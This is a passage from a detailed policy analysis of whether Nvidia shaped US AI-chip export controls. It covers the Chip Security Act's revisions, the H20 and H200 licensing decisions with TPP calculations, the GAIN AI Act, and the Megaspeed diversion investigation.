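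Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later. The U.S. Congress' record of that bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists three more Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois, as original sponsors.

The largest changes came within ten weeks. A draft dated 15 July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' revised *Chip Security Act* (2025), still has its edits visible. The drafters crossed out 180 days and wrote in one year. They deleted the study of workload checks and of ways to alter smuggled chips, and added that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch or location-tracking hardware. They also listed what could count as a mechanism:

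- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips
- a timed signal between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

Later versions of the bill call the company's certification an "attestation", but it is the company's statement about its inventory, not the cryptographic statement that a chip generates about itself.

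The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further revision in March 2026. The mechanism no longer had to verify where a chip was, only whether someone had illegally diverted it, according to the clauses quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In June, Huizenga proposed an amendment that would have added a softer version of the act to the House's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

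| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What it must verify | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible location check | Audits, company certifications, signals, others | The same | The same |
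| Reports to BIS | Credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Every failure to rule out diversion | Commerce may require the same reports |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory within 2 more years | Mandatory within 2 more years | Optional | Optional |

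In every version of the bill, Commerce decides which methods are acceptable, so Nvidia could not just pick the cheapest. The June amendment would also let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. Certification suits a hyperscaler that owns and runs its data centres abroad, while neoclouds and their suppliers would probably face audits or signals. Nvidia made a similar distinction when it required only neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

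The bill covers chips according to their export-control category, regardless of who designed them. The original covered advanced AI chips and computers containing them, and the July draft let Commerce narrow this to products marketed for AI data centres. The June amendment excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything already in the United States. A chip already abroad would apparently be covered only if someone re-exported it or transferred it to another user, which leaves out most of the chips Nvidia has already shipped.

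Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Originally, a licence holder had to report only if it learned that something had gone wrong. Under the committee's text, BIS would also receive a report on any chip whose mechanism could not rule out diversion, once the owner had had reasonable time to repair it. This would include chips that stopped responding. The June amendment let Commerce decide whether to impose this reporting rule, but it also let the department demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips, while the original bill covered only licence holders.

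Rehman, who notes having no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could return or hide chips before the inspectors arrived. That is a fair criticism of the text, although Commerce could require surprise visits in its rule. Rehman also points out that stronger mechanisms might now arrive four years after enactment; the limit in the 2025 bill was three.

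None of this proves that Nvidia or its allies weakened the bill. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), lengthened the deadlines, but gives no evidence, and the drafts include no reasons for the edits. The SIA objected publicly in March 2026, eight months after the July draft doubled the main deadline and added audits. Companies may well have lobbied privately before that. Legislators may also have hesitated to require a technology that no chip company had released.

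### What Nvidia said it could do

The committee vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. US officials had also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government described a voice vote, but wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records 42 votes in favour and none against. Either way, Nvidia had no visible bloc of allies on the committee.

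The SIA, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month, calling the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster, a physicist who sits on the House science committee, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

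Foster is the only source for this account. He said that the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster also has a reason to present tracking as easy, because he is a sponsor of the bill and plans to introduce a stricter one that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect.

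His story is still plausible. Three months before the SIA's objection, Nvidia had confirmed that it had built location software. The SIA's word "untested" was reasonable in March if it meant a mandatory system facing determined smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, at least for Nvidia's newest chips. It is even harder to defend for the bill as a whole, because the committee's text also accepted audits, and companies have long counted their equipment.

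Both statements could be honest. The SIA speaks for many firms, and some of them may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence. An engineer who says a feature is possible may mean only that a chip can respond to a signal, not that the response would stay reliable if a well-equipped smuggler attacked the system. But if Foster is right, Nvidia knew the answer to a question Congress was still debating and let its trade association express doubt about it.

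Legislators who depend on a regulated firm for technical facts can learn little from its objections. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that a measure is feasible or infeasible. The firm will certainly call it infeasible if that is true, and there is an 80% chance that it will do so even if the measure is feasible, because compliance would cost it money. When the firm objects, the probability that the measure really is infeasible rises only from 50% to

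0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%.

An admission that the measure is feasible is much more informative than a denial, because a firm rarely gains by exaggerating its ability to meet a rule it opposes. But Nvidia's alleged admission was private and unwritten, so Foster could use it in his own judgement, while other members had only his word for it. A committee could have asked Nvidia in writing or under oath, or paid an independent laboratory to test the software.

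Congress isn't well equipped to settle such questions itself. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work. An early draft of the measure also looks unfinished. In August 2025 Huizenga prepared an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) for the U.S. House of Representatives, in an early attempt to attach the measure to a defence bill. The amendment set the deadline for a report on a study a year before the deadline for the study itself. A bracketed note beside the clause on tracking chips read, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

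Every version of the Act requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, so the vendor's knowledge matters even more. A vendor that keeps a working system secret until then may be able to argue for a weaker rule, while one that releases its system, as Nvidia has, shows officials what they can demand.

### The case against the bill

The most serious technical objection is that location-verification features could give attackers a new way into systems that use American chips, including those of allied countries, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. A feature on every exported chip would be an attractive target, and so would a government list of the chips' locations.

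The danger depends on what the feature can do. An attacker who took over a remote kill switch could shut down data centres, while one who took over software that only reads data and answers signals would learn a good deal about the data centre but could not switch off its chips through that software. The July 2025 draft addressed much of this objection by making clear that the Act did not require a kill switch or any feature that would "undermine" cybersecurity. The June amendment softened the cybersecurity assurance slightly by changing "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine".

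Foreign customers could also lose trust in the chips. Even honest buyers may not want Washington to keep a record of every chip's location and user, and some countries restrict the export of such data. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to work out how the rule would apply in those countries. After reports in July 2026 that the bill would go into the Senate's defence package with two other export-control bills, the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's complaint is weak evidence of how customers in Malaysia or Brazil would react, since the bill is meant to keep chips out of China.

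Estimates of the Act's cost cover only part of it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year. The office expects private firms to spend less than $214 million, the legal threshold for a large mandate, on supplying information on request. But it does not treat new conditions on an export licence as mandates, so that comparison leaves out the cost of building and running the tracking system. The staffing estimate suggests that about ten officials would have to write the rule, process licences and look for unlicensed exporters, while dealing with a company that has far more engineers.

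If American chips come with monitoring and a foreign rival's do not, some buyers may choose the rival. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in November to pass the defence bill without the chip measures because he thought they would harm the American industry. The chip bill's sponsors expect the opposite effect. According to its 2025 text, better protection against smuggling would let the government approve larger and faster shipments to allies. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country that exports such chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

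It is uncertain which effect would be larger. Under the June amendment, Commerce would review foreign competition every year and could waive the requirements under certain conditions. The requirements would have to place an undue burden on American firms and conflict with national security, and Commerce's other export powers would have to have failed to deal with the foreign chips. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Much of the data on lost sales would presumably come from Nvidia.

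### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia's influence is easier to see in the fate of another bill, the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.

Faisal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the measure with the White House's backing. The company said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would therefore solve a problem that did not exist. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which would have moved them ahead of Chinese buyers during a shortage.

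Nvidia's size had helped to create these opponents, because customers with few other suppliers care a great deal about their place in the queue. The opponents still lost. Republican senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Faisal quotes the $5 million figure from a hearing, and it is about 0.2% of the $2.4 billion Nvidia made from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter.

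At that price, a much smaller company could have afforded the same campaign. It might not have had the administration's support, but it isn't clear how much of that support Nvidia won through its importance, since the administration had its own reasons to keep control of trade with China. The safest reading is that Nvidia and the White House together could keep a measure out of one year's defence bill, even though Amazon and Microsoft supported it.

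After Nvidia stopped the GAIN AI Act, it faced a stricter bill. Banks returned in April 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar all sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The GAIN AI Act would have let Nvidia sell such chips there if American buyers had turned them down and it had an export licence.

### What changed in November 2026

Support for the Chip Security Act was already strong before November. Chow reported in July that the Senate planned for its defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. But in mid-November Newsroom America still described the three measures as under consideration, and Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly endorsed them.

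By then Nvidia's political position had worsened sharply. Newsroom America linked the new attention to chip tracking to Huang's resignation and to a reported affair with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy. Whether or not the allegation was true, it tied Nvidia's leadership to China, the country the bills were about. President Trump publicly called for Tim Cook of Apple to replace Huang. The White House had sided with Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, so wavering Republicans probably took the president's public break with its chief executive as a sign that they could vote for controls without crossing him.

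At the end of November, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which also made it difficult to keep arguing that tracking was impractical. Huang, still Nvidia's chief executive, testified to Scott's committee on 3 December and acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks asked how Huang could now support a bill that Nvidia had lobbied against.

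Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott had first signalled his support that day. He approved the three bills for the defence package shortly before opening the hearing, so Huang's testimony cannot have persuaded him. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass them. In a survey Banks cited, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, though the question was about sales, not tracking.

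On this evidence, Nvidia did not have a veto over the Chip Security Act. The bill took at least 19 months, but many bills take that long, and no source shows how much of that time was due to Nvidia. The text became weaker, mostly in the first ten weeks, for reasons nobody has documented. Nvidia came closest to a veto with the GAIN AI Act, but it needed White House support. Once that support weakened, Nvidia's dominance may have hurt it, because anger about smuggled chips was directed at one company and one chief executive.

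Nvidia will have another chance to shape the rule if the defence bill passes. Faisal describes a measure that would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which would leave Commerce to decide how much companies must do. Under the June amendment's timetable, Commerce would start consulting industry immediately, send Congress recommendations after 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the bill were enacted in late December 2026, the recommendations would be due in July 2027.

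## The H20 and H200 decisions on sales to China

Far fewer people have to agree to a limit on which chips can be sold to China than had to agree to the Chip Security Act. BIS can set a limit by issuing a final rule without first seeking public comment, or by sending a letter to the company concerned. It has changed the limits several times since 2022, usually in response to a particular Nvidia chip. If Nvidia has a veto over any part of compute governance, it should be visible in these decisions.

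### How the rules define a restricted chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because each step contains two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. Vendors' advertised speeds usually count individual operations already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it.

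BIS added a second measure in October 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a vendor from escaping the limit by selling one powerful chip as several small ones. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China, or in the weaker cases at least advance notice to BIS, if it met any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
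- TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more

Nvidia's H200 and H20 show how a vendor can design a chip to fit such a limit. Both use about 814 square millimetres of Hopper-generation silicon, but Nvidia disabled most of the H20's arithmetic. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion.

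H200: TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832; density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368; density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H200 is far over every limit. The H20 is 32 points, or just over 1%, below the 2,400 limit, and its performance density is a little under the 3.2 limit. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance.

TPP leaves out memory, however. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100, which the same rule barred from China.

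| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Restricted since 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | No licence needed until April 2025 |
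| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | about 900 GB/s | 6.0 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

### 2022 to 2024: designing around the line

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. It gave AMD a similar instruction about the MI250. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter. In October BIS turned these instructions into a general rule, which restricted any chip that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scores 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set the thresholds to cover it.

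Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, and it could do so without asking permission because the rules restricted only chips that met both the processing-power and link-speed thresholds. In November 2022 it released the A800, an A100 with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but each chip could still calculate as fast as the original.

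By the summer of 2023 BIS was preparing to close the gap in its export controls. Huang and the heads of Intel and Qualcomm went to Washington in July to argue against new limits, and the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked for a pause. BIS went ahead anyway. In October it dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement. It then told Nvidia to comply at once instead of after the usual 30 days.

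Nvidia responded with the H20. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the export threshold and the chip still enabled AI, she would control it the next day. She left office in January 2025 without restricting the H20. Nvidia earned $17 billion from China and Hong Kong in the year that ended that month, though not all of it came from the H20. There is no public evidence that Nvidia persuaded Raimondo not to restrict the chip, and BIS had spent much of her last year in office on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system.

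Nvidia opposed that rule loudly, and in May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce the rule. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that protests came from US partners and allies as well as industry.

### 2025: a ban, a reversal and a 15% share

In early April 2025 the Trump administration was considering a ban on the H20. NPR reported on 9 April that it had dropped the idea after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, the president's club in Florida. The government told Nvidia the same day that the H20 would need a licence, so the dinner was not proof of Nvidia's influence.

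The letter applied to the H20 and to any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had noticed that TPP measures neither property, and they used an Nvidia product to set the new threshold. AMD also needed a licence to sell the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million.

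The reversal came three months later, in July, when Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. The company prepared to resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Huang had met Trump at the White House a few days before, but Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China older chips would get its developers hooked on American technology.

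In August the administration set the price of the licences at 15% of revenue from sales in China, for both Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. This is unusually direct evidence linking what Nvidia wanted to what the government decided, although it concerns the price of the licences and not the decision to grant them. Nvidia then sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending that October, as Beijing discouraged purchases.

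### The H200

Nvidia most wanted permission to sell China a version of Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. In August 2025, Trump suggested that he might allow a version with 30% to 50% less performance. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked him out of it before he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that October. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

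On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced a compromise under which Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and the US government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation old, but it could do almost seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. The announcement covered AMD's MI325X on the same terms, according to a law firm briefing on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect five weeks later with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000. In its summary, BIS describes these chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its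 equivalents".

The easing applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips must therefore stop at an American laboratory for testing on the way to China, which lets the US government charge a 25% import tariff. Taxing imports probably also avoids the legal doubt about the 15% arrangement, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

To use the permission, a vendor must certify that its exports will not delay any American customer's order, and its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to users in the United States. These conditions give American buyers a weaker form of the right of first refusal that the GAIN AI Act would have given them. They rely largely on the vendor's own figures, which BIS has committed to checking.

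Another condition is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a vendor cannot design a new chip to fall just under the limit of 21,000, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20 under earlier limits. The testing condition also makes officials less dependent on the vendor for technical facts, because a laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must itself measure the performance of a sample of the chips.

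By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Huamani and Rugaber's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did not release these figures until November, in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

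Deliveries were slow to follow approval. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*), though Beijing was already holding back imports.

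The US government had tightened other chip rules the day before. Its interim rule of 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of capacity, equal to about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The January policy on the H200 remained in force, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November that the older chips needed no further restrictions. In early December 2026, Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China but had chosen not to ship them.

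### Why the administration relaxed the limits

Nvidia tried to influence these decisions. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, led the effort and spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told the December hearing that Huang had put profit ahead of national security with the help of friends in the administration (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

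Lobbying this constant is hard to use as evidence, because any loosening or tightening of the rules will come shortly after some of it. A better test is whether officials did things for Nvidia that they would not otherwise have done. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of The Information's sources said he sometimes told staff to go ahead despite other departments' objections. That is consistent with a captured agency, but also with an official carrying out a policy that the president had announced and other departments disliked.

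The trade explanation fits the dates at least as well. The H20 ban came during a week when the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other. Its reversal followed a truce over magnets, and the H200 decision followed the summit in South Korea. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated advanced chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with. If so, Nvidia's products mattered because China wanted them, and the company's lobbying may have changed little.

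This explanation does not easily account for the revenue shares, which gave China nothing and suggest that raising money was also a motive. A quarter of the $2.4 billion in sales would be about $600 million, more than it costs to run BIS for a year. That is a trivial part of the federal budget, but it gives the government a financial interest in approving exports that its own agency is supposed to police.

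The administration officially gave the third reason, that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang made the same point in the first principle he gave the Senate, that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Sales could plausibly have this effect, because CUDA makes it hard for developers to leave Nvidia.

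Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make this argument. Officials may have reached the same view independently, or Nvidia may have persuaded them of it, either because it is true or only because it suits the company. The public record is not enough to tell which of these happened, but one can still ask whether the policy is achieving its aim.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a February 2026 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran concluded that the United States appeared to be giving up a short-term advantage without getting the long-term Chinese dependence it wanted. China was still pushing to replace American technology at every level, and had reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. Tang and Tran expected the H200 to relieve China's shortage temporarily while its own production grew. They cited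 an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026.

The memo appeared a few weeks after the rule, too early to observe how developers would behave. Later events support its forecast that Beijing would control the flow of chips, but they do not quite refute the theory that imported chips keep Chinese developers on American technology. If imports had no such effect, Beijing would have less reason to limit them, so its resistance suggests that it takes the risk of dependence seriously. Still, Washington's plan to make China dependent on American chips fails if Beijing can decline them.

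Before the rule took effect, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said that China was "rejecting" the H200. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his remark on the day BIS released the policy. The administration went ahead anyway, so either it expected Beijing to change its mind or keeping developers on CUDA was not the main purpose.

All three explanations are probably partly right. Nvidia could reach the president, who was willing to trade chips for other things, and the technology argument gave both a respectable reason for the sales. But Nvidia did not have a veto, since it failed to prevent the restrictions of 2022 and 2023 or the H20 ban, and it never got permission to sell Blackwell chips to China. In November 2026, Nvidia still had remarkable access to the administration. Huang testified that Trump had phoned him twice during his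 brief absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Yet the government issued its new restrictions during that absence.

The drafting of the rule also moved out of the Commerce Department, the department Nvidia knew best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign that the Huang affair was influencing policy. This suggests that a vendor's influence can disappear within a week if it depends on its chief executive's standing with the president.

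### Would several vendors have bargained differently?

AMD is the only available comparison, and the US government has treated it almost the same way as Nvidia at each step. Both companies received export-control letters in 2022 and needed licences for their China-market chips from April 2025. Both accepted a US government cut of 15%, and later 25%, on chip sales to China. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

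AMD may have received the same terms as Nvidia because officials regulate performance and would have offered those terms to any American vendor. Or Nvidia may have done the bargaining and AMD benefited without having to, much as Olson's theory of collective action predicts for the smaller members of a group. Trump's account of the 15% rate supports the second explanation, because he described haggling with Huang, and AMD then paid the rate Huang had obtained.

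The TPP limit of 21,000, however, suggests that a company does not need to dominate the market for officials to set a limit to suit its chip. BIS named the H200 first, but the H200 would have qualified under a limit of 16,000. The limit more closely matches AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,800 is 99% of the maximum. AMD may have asked for this, or BIS may have wanted to avoid favouring one company. In either case, a vendor with a small fraction of Nvidia's sales got a limit that suited its product.

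The government might have collected more for the licences if several equal vendors had competed for them. If it allowed the sale of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, with the 75% margin that Huxiu reported for Nvidia, revenue would be $3 billion and profit before any payment to the government would be $2.25 billion. A 25% share of revenue would cost the vendor $750 million and leave it $1.5 billion. If five companies with interchangeable chips had to bid for those licences, each would rather accept a small profit than none, and the payment to the government could rise towards the full $2.25 billion. AMD could not put that pressure on Nvidia, partly because its chips do not run CUDA and partly because the government offered both companies the same terms instead of making them compete.

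A higher price alone would not have reduced the number of chips sent to China, and it would have given the government a stronger financial reason to approve sales. Having more vendors would not have changed the volume cap much either, because each vendor may send China up to half of what it ships to American users. Ten equal vendors with the same combined American sales would have the same combined limit as one.

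## Megaspeed and Nvidia as the compliance counterparty

Officials enforcing a limit on chip sales need someone in the industry to turn away forbidden buyers and answer questions about the others. With one dominant vendor, they should have one obvious company to ask. The US government has tested this in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was for a time one of Nvidia's biggest customers in South East Asia.

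Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show it bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. US officials suspect some of the chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it as of the start of December 2026.

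### What is established about the sales

According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

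*Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) dates the visit to 24 June and calls it a voluntary post-shipment check, in which inspectors see whether exported goods are where they should be. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and learned of the American interest only that day. Neither government has published what the inspectors found.

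So far this supports the chokepoint argument. Investigators sent one request to one company, and about a month later that company had stopped selling.

Megaspeed apparently kept receiving Nvidia chips after Nvidia banned sales to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or a sixth of its known purchases. The first GB300 systems reached a customer only in July 2025, so these chips almost certainly left Nvidia after it blacklisted Megaspeed. A server maker may have been filling an order from before June, or a partner may have ignored the ban. Nvidia says the ban has never lapsed and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but 17,544 new chips are hard to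 explain as spare parts.

Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The chips in the November shipment cost about $45,000 each on average. At $30,000 to $45,000 each, $4.8 billion would have bought roughly 107,000 to 160,000 chips. The uncounted 50,000 would then be roughly a third to a half of Megaspeed's purchases, assuming that the count and the trade records cover the same period.

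Nvidia's physical checks are also in dispute. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that its inspections had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, though they may have known their tenant under another name. Nvidia declined to comment.

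The evidence of diversion is circumstantial. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Smuggling could explain the mismatch, but so could undisclosed sites or chips in storage. In October 2025 The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described a near-empty office in Singapore and data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Nvidia told the newspaper there was no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

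Megaspeed could have been a forbidden buyer even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is. Megaspeed's ownership is therefore as important as the location of its machines. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership.

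### Where the chain loses sight of the user

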